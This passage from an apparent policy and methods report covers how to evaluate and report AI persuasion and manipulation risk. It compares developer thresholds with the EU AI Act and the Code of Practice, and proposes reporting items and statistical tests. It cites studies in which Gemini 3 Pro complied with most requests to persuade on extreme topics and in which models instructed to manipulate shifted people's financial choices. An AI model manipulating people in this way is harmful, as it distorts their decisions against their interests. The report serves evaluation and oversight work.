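The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework had no threshold for persuasion. Both focused on other dangers, such as biological weapons.

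A capability threshold does not determine which requests a model will agree to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request, although Google was the company with a manipulation threshold.

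External testers hired by Google seem to have reached a different conclusion. According to Google DeepMind, they sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Both findings could be true if many of those prompts did not ask for persuasion, or if the testers did not count calmly worded persuasion as overtly harmful. Neither test measured whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

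### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Another clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

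The Act's baseline is what the person would have decided without the manipulation, although an experiment can estimate this only for a group. The Act does not state how large an effect has to be, or how much financial loss or suffering counts as significant harm.

An average effect would not settle an Article 5 case. A chatbot that tricked one pensioner out of her savings might break the law even if it had no effect on most users. The chatbot that steered 61.1% of people to sponsored books had a large effect, but choosing a different free book is hardly significant harm.

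Akbulut and colleagues measured effects that fall short of the Act's standard, partly to detect small harms that could add up across society. Their results can help a developer find a risk, but they do not show whether a product would break the law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The chapter describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

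Developers who sign the Code must define measurable levels of risk, test their models and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the levels themselves, so the Code does not set an effect size either. A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the same four categories and defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm.

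OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to assess manipulation for the European market whether or not their own frameworks include a threshold for it.

### Four points of comparison

| | Google DeepMind's threshold | OpenAI's former category | AI Act, Article 5 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Changed beliefs and behaviour, leading to severe harm | Persuasiveness of the model's content | A distorted decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Distorted beliefs or behaviour |
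| Comparator | A baseline without generative AI, not described further | Ordinary human writing at the medium level | The decision the person would otherwise have made | No specific comparator for the effect |
| Magnitude | "Substantially", with no figure | Described in words, with no figure | "Appreciably" and "significant", with no figures | Developers set their own levels |
| Scale of use | Severe harm, with no number of users | No number of users | One person can be enough | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

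The same experiment could therefore support different conclusions under different frameworks. If a model defrauds a few people very effectively, Article 5 may apply even though the harm is far below Google DeepMind's severe level. If a model slightly influences millions of voters, each voter may suffer no significant harm, but the Code clearly covers the case because it addresses influence on large populations.

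### Why developers leave the magnitude open

Google DeepMind describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent" and its threshold as exploratory, so the threshold may change substantially. The company accepts that its risk assessments often involve some subjective judgement. It recommends less costly security for this threshold than for its most serious AI-research thresholds, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and society to have ways to defend itself.

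The nine studies give another reason to be cautious about relying on a single number. Suppose a company treated any odds ratio above 2 for flipped beliefs as dangerous. With explicit steering, Gemini 3 Pro would count as dangerous in policy (2.10) and finance (3.44) but not in health (1.42). Better policy cards could have brought the policy ratio below 2 without making the model any less persuasive. A number taken from small bets on invented funds would also have no clear connection to how much money people would lose to real fraud.

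These are good reasons for making a threshold provisional and for not using an odds ratio without its baseline, but not for withholding the figure or judgement a company has already used to compare its results with an alert threshold. Google DeepMind could have described Gemini 3 Pro's result as, for example, half the effect that would trigger an alert, while warning that the trigger might change. Without this, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement that the effect was too small to matter.

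## Reporting standards for claims of dangerous influence

If companies and researchers followed an agreed list of what to report, outsiders could check a company's assessment of its model or a researcher's warning about it. No such list is widely used for AI influence, but guidelines for medical trials and for tests of chemical and biological capabilities already contain most of the items it would need.

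### What existing guidelines ask for

CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a list of 30 items. Researchers must say where they registered the trial, describe what the comparison group received, name the outcomes they chose in advance and account for everyone who dropped out of each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they must give the absolute effect as well as the relative one. If support rose from 40% to 48%, for example, they would have to report the rise of 8 percentage points as well as the relative increase of a fifth.

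A review covering 16,604 trials found that trial reports in journals endorsing CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. The guideline may not have caused this difference, since careful researchers may prefer those journals. A complete report can also describe a bad trial, and Hopewell and colleagues say that the CONSORT checklist is not meant for assessing quality.

AI developers have a comparable guideline for tests in which a model answers questions about chemistry or biology. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish with new models. Under these criteria, developers should describe the threat, state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and identify the model version and the safeguards that were active. They should also say what evidence would have changed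 their conclusion, and whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand.

STREAM also covers human comparators, drawing on Wei and colleagues' (2025) recommendations for human baselines in AI evaluation. A report should give the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how much time and which tools they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Few reports on AI models do this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test how well models interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. In persuasion research, leaving out the time limit could hide the main reason for a result, since the AI's lead over champion debaters disappeared when it had to write at their length and speed.

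STREAM does not fully cover experiments on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these experiments. Researchers should analyse all participants in their assigned groups, keep the model version fixed, record who actually used the AI, and decide before the analysis how large an effect must be to matter in practice. The guidelines mainly concern how well people perform tasks with AI, so they need adapting for persuasion. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

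Other recent guidance covers related topics. A 2026 draft by NIST, the US standards agency, covers only automated tests of models. GUIDE-LLM, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), is a checklist for behavioural scientists to report how they used language models in their research.

Companies have reason to adopt stricter reporting standards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises existing studies of how far AI helps people do harm, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and methods that cannot be compared. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show that a company can do better. They studied whether Amazon's models helped people with little training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological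 or nuclear weapons. They defined the participants, the threat and the comparison in advance. People without the model had an ordinary search engine, so the study measured what the model added to tools that anyone can use.

### A minimum report

The table below adapts these guidelines to persuasion and steering. The last column gives each item's source, or "new" if the item is proposed here.

| Item | What to report | Origin |
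|---|---|---|
| Outcome and base rate | What people said or did, and how often they did it without the influence | CONSORT |
| Chance rate or control group | How often random choices would hit the target, or what the control group received | CONSORT for control groups; chance rate new |
| Simpler method | How well a leaflet, a search engine or a fixed rule did in the same experiment | Adapted from Gupta and colleagues |
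| Human comparator | Number, skill, pay, preparation, medium and time limit | STREAM; medium new |
| Absolute effect | The difference in percentage points or scale points, with a 95% interval | CONSORT |
| Follow-up | The effect after a stated delay, and the share of each group who answered | CONSORT for losses; a required follow-up entry new |
| Exposure in ordinary use | The share of people who would meet the influence without being paid to | New |
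| Everything tried | The number of models, prompts, topics and outcomes, including failures | Extended from STREAM |
| Preregistration | Where and when the researchers filed their plan, and how they departed from it | CONSORT and STREAM |
| Harm scenario | Who would use the model, on whom, and what the victims would lose | STREAM |

Researchers may write "not measured" for any item they did not study. They must then limit their claims to what they measured. For example, a team that did no follow-up can report that a chatbot changed people's answers, but not that it changed their minds permanently.

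Developers can report everything they tried without publishing details that would help fraudsters. STREAM allows developers to leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them in the report. A company could withhold its most manipulative prompts in the same way and still publish how many it tested.

All ten items fit into one sentence, though a long one. This example is invented:

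> A preregistered trial tested whether a bus company could covertly swing a referendum on free buses. Of 2,000 residents who chatted with an AI using the best of 12 prompts from an earlier pilot, 56% backed free buses, compared with 50% after an AI chat about gardening, 53% after reading a leaflet and 54% after a ten-minute text chat with a canvasser. The 20 canvassers were experienced, earned £30 an hour and had a day to prepare. The AI's effect compared with the gardening chat was 6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1) at first and 2 points (−1.5 to 5.5) a month later, when 80% of each group answered again. When the company texted residents a link to the chatbot, only 2% used it.

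A writer would normally split this into several sentences, but it includes everything a sceptical reader needs. With 2,000 people in each group, the AI's 3-point lead over the leaflet has an interval from −0.1 to 6.1, so the trial does not show that the company needs AI. Multiplying the 6 points by the 2% who used the chatbot gives a change of 0.12 points across the city.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also has a template sentence, which includes the population, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the study period, and ends with a warning that wider claims need more evidence. The template does not include a simpler method, the number of people the influence would reach or the conditions that failed. These omissions matter most when someone claims that a model is dangerous.

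### A ladder of claims

"AI can influence people" could mean anything from a changed response on a survey slider to a stolen election. The proposed ladder distinguishes five claims and lists the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory effect | Random assignment or a sound chance rate, and an interval that excludes zero | Whether the change lasts |
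| Lasting effect | A second measurement, after a delay that suits the harm scenario, that still excludes zero | Whether people act on it |
| Costly action | Recorded behaviour that costs people money, effort or privacy | Whether they would meet the influence outside a study |
| Effect in ordinary use | A randomised trial among people using the system for their own purposes, averaged over everyone assigned | Whether it adds up to serious harm |
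| Effect at scale | The number of people reached, the effect on them and the harm to each, minus what existing methods achieve | How well society would adapt |

The harm scenario determines which steps matter. A fraudster, for example, needs the victim to take a costly action but doesn't need the effect to last. Anyone claiming dangerous influence should therefore name the steps that have evidence and the relevant steps that lack it, not only the highest step reached.

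Evidence for one step does not guarantee the one below it. A company that tested only attitudes and stopped when it found no effect would have missed some of the strategies that worked in the petition experiments.

The last step will usually require a calculation, because no experiment can include a whole electorate. But a company that releases a model in stages could choose the first regions at random and survey people in every region before the rest get access. This would measure the combined effect of reach and persuasion, provided the company agreed in advance to publish the result.

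### How many people a test needs

Small effects on large populations can matter, but detecting them takes enormous samples. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares expected in the control and treatment groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% requires 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group.

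| Rise from 50%, in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 385 |
| 5 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 157,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Two groups of 39,000 would cost nearly $190,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on the survey platform Prolific. They would also require about 70% of the 110,000 active users the platform had in the US.

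Researchers can save money by using a finer measure. In the bus experiment, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on the 0–100 scale. Detecting a 1-point change in the average would take about 9,800 people per group, or about 3,500 if the analysis also used participants' initial ratings and these had a correlation of 0.8 with their final ratings. But a study of a close election may still need a larger sample to measure votes, because a change in the average rating doesn't show how many votes changed.

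### How to support a negative claim

A company that tests too few people will probably find no significant effect, whether or not its model is dangerous. Researchers often treat such results as proof that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

Tests of dangerous capabilities carry the same risk. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The experiment found no significant difference in the quality of the plans (p = 0.64), but with only 15 teams it could not rule out considerable help from the model.

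The evidence for a negative claim should be an upper bound on the effect. The company first fixes a threshold, the smallest effect that would worry it. It may then claim that the model is below the threshold only if

estimated effect + 1.96 × standard error < threshold

The left-hand side is the top of the 95% interval. Lakens describes this kind of one-sided test against an upper bound. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the related test for showing that an effect is negligible in either direction. Both tests normally use a 90% interval, with 1.645 in place of 1.96. Using the stricter 1.96 is a new proposal for safety claims, because clearing a dangerous model is usually worse than testing a safe one again. If a model's true effect were exactly at the threshold, the stricter rule would wrongly clear it about once in 40 tests instead of once in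 20.

| Position of the 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the threshold | The effect is below the threshold under the conditions tested |
| Entirely above the threshold | The effect exceeds the threshold |
| Includes the threshold | Undetermined, whether or not the interval also includes zero |

The threshold should come from the harm scenario. Suppose a company uses its chatbot to try to overturn an election in which one candidate leads by 50.5% to 49.5%. Moving 0.5% of voters would produce a tie. If 20% of voters use the chatbot, the company would have to shift support among its users by more than 0.5 / 0.20, or 2.5 percentage points.

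The covert experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why the upper bound matters. The estimated effect on the hypothetical vote was 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not significant, but it also includes the 2.5-point threshold, so by this standard the result is undetermined. If the true effect were 1 point, the study would have needed about 16,500 people instead of 2,566 to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 2.5 points. Velez and colleagues never set such a threshold, so this is an illustration and not a test that their study failed.

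A company has to fix the confidence level in advance as well as the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5 points, the same result would pass under the usual 90% interval, which ends at about 3.3, and fail under the 95% interval. Anyone who chose the interval after seeing the data could decide whether the result passed.

Showing that a model's effect is below a threshold takes many more participants as the true effect approaches that threshold. For a threshold of 5 percentage points, with support near 50%, a study needs about 1,600 people per group if the model has no effect, 9,800 if its true effect is 3 points and 39,000 if it is 4. Current models clearly change opinions in experiments, so companies should not plan their studies as though the true effect were zero.

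If the scenario covers politics, finance and health, the upper bound has to be below the threshold in all three. A study with an 80% chance of passing in each area has about a 51% chance of passing in all three (0.8³), assuming the results are independent. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires roughly one and a half times as many people in each area.

An upper bound also applies only to attempts no stronger than the one tested, so the persuader in the experiment should have the best available prompts and tools, and no safeguard that a determined criminal could remove. STREAM already calls for developers to describe this preparation in detail.

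Another new proposal is that every negative claim should be supported by a positive control, an influence that researchers already know works. If even that has no effect in the experiment, the participants were probably inattentive or the questions too crude. The overt conversation in Velez and colleagues' study was a good positive control because it showed that their survey could detect a change of opinion.

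When the interval includes the threshold, researchers should say so in the report. Similarly, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends that researchers with an ordinary null result call the data inconclusive, rather than conclude that there is no effect, if the interval contains effects that could matter in practice.

### Three claims rewritten

"AI steers people 70% of the time" leaves out the chance rate, the task and the fact that a simple rule did equally well. It could read:

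In an online game, 157 people made 100 choices each between two squares while an AI timed one-cent rewards to steer them toward a target square. They picked the target 70% of the time on average (roughly 68% to 72%), 20 percentage points more than chance. In a separate study, a hand-written rule reached 69.8%.

The interval is an estimate that assumes these players varied as much as those who faced the hand-written rule. The rewritten claim is about a laboratory effect. A journalist with less space could write that an AI "nudged players towards one of two buttons, about as well as a simple rule did."

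"AI out-persuades experts" is much closer to the evidence, but it omits the medium, the subject and the size of the lead. Using the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, it could read:

In preregistered text chats about UK policy, AI models moved paid participants' agreement 4.6 points further on a 0–100 scale than 56 elite debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), measured immediately afterwards. The debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. They had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. In a second experiment, AI limited to human length and speed performed about as well as coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

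A claim of "about as well" also needs a threshold for how large a difference matters. The interval establishes a tie if differences of less than 2 points are too small to matter, but the result is inconclusive if a 1-point difference matters. The effect of the coaching is also uncertain. It was estimated at 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing or closed a substantial part of the gap.

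The third claim, that a model is below a manipulation threshold, is the hardest to rewrite because Google DeepMind published its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro without a threshold or an effect size. The investment result from Akbulut and colleagues can serve as an example. When instructed to manipulate, the model got 62% of people to risk some of their bonus, compared with 52% for the cards. The interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a rise of about 6 to 14 percentage points.

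With a threshold of 15 points, this model would pass. With 10 the result would be undetermined, and with 5 the model would exceed the threshold. If the company had chosen 15 points before the test, its claim could read:

> We set an alert threshold of 15 percentage points for the increase in the share of people who would risk part of a small bonus after talking to the model rather than reading one-sided cards. When instructed to manipulate, the model raised the share by 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14), which is below the threshold for single conversations about small investments. We did not measure repeated use, larger sums or how long the effect lasted.

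The company would also have to justify the 15 points with a harm scenario, state how many prompts it tried, and report results for the other domains. Ideally, it would count only people who followed the model's recommendation. But even this short version would let outsiders dispute the threshold.

### Cost, speed, ethics and early warnings

Most items on the list take little extra work, because researchers already know how many prompts they tried and how many people dropped out. Follow-ups, expert persuaders and field trials are expensive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams would struggle to meet its demands, but argues against partial adoption because a strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. This is true of broad claims, but a student who can afford only one experiment can still make a sound claim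 about a laboratory effect if the claim is limited to that effect. A large AI company that declares its model safe for the public has less excuse for partial adoption, since $190,000 is small compared with the cost of developing the model.

Model releases are harder to handle because a company may replace a model before a six-month follow-up is complete. Developers could run an ongoing experiment with fixed topics, control groups and thresholds, and add each new model as another group. Including one old model every time would show whether a higher score came from a more persuasive model or from more persuadable participants. On release day, the company could publish the immediate effect and a date for the follow-up. As McCaslin and colleagues warn, the company should not rely only on comparisons with other models.

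Reporting standards cannot require experiments to prove serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm is indefensible, and their own participants had to watch a debriefing video and pass a comprehension quiz. Researchers can instead use harmless actions that call for the same skill, such as giving to charity, and vary the stakes. Concern about larger sums is more reasonable if an AI's effect is the same for bonuses of £1, £10 and £50 than if it shrinks quickly as the bonus grows. Researchers can also test protective measures, for example by warning a randomly chosen group of an existing chatbot's users about scams and comparing how many people lose money with and without the warning. This would not isolate the AI's influence, but it could show how much of the harm a warning prevents.

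Strict standards could also delay warnings. If nobody could raise an alarm before completing the ladder, the public would already have been using the model for months. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by separating preliminary signals from confirmed findings, and persuasion researchers could do the same. A laboratory effect is enough to justify a warning if researchers state which steps are still untested.

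The level of proof required should also depend on the decision. For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance cut-off of 0.005 instead of 0.05, but allows looser cut-offs for replications and very large preregistered studies. With the stricter cut-off, detecting a 1-point change would take about 67,000 people per group instead of 39,000. The stricter cut-off is sensible before a government bans a product, but too demanding for deciding whether to run another test, because a false alarm would waste only that test.

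Companies could misuse the ladder in the opposite way, by citing the lack of demonstrated harm in ordinary use as evidence of safety. If nobody has run the trial, the entry for that step is "not measured," which supports neither a claim of safety nor a claim of danger.
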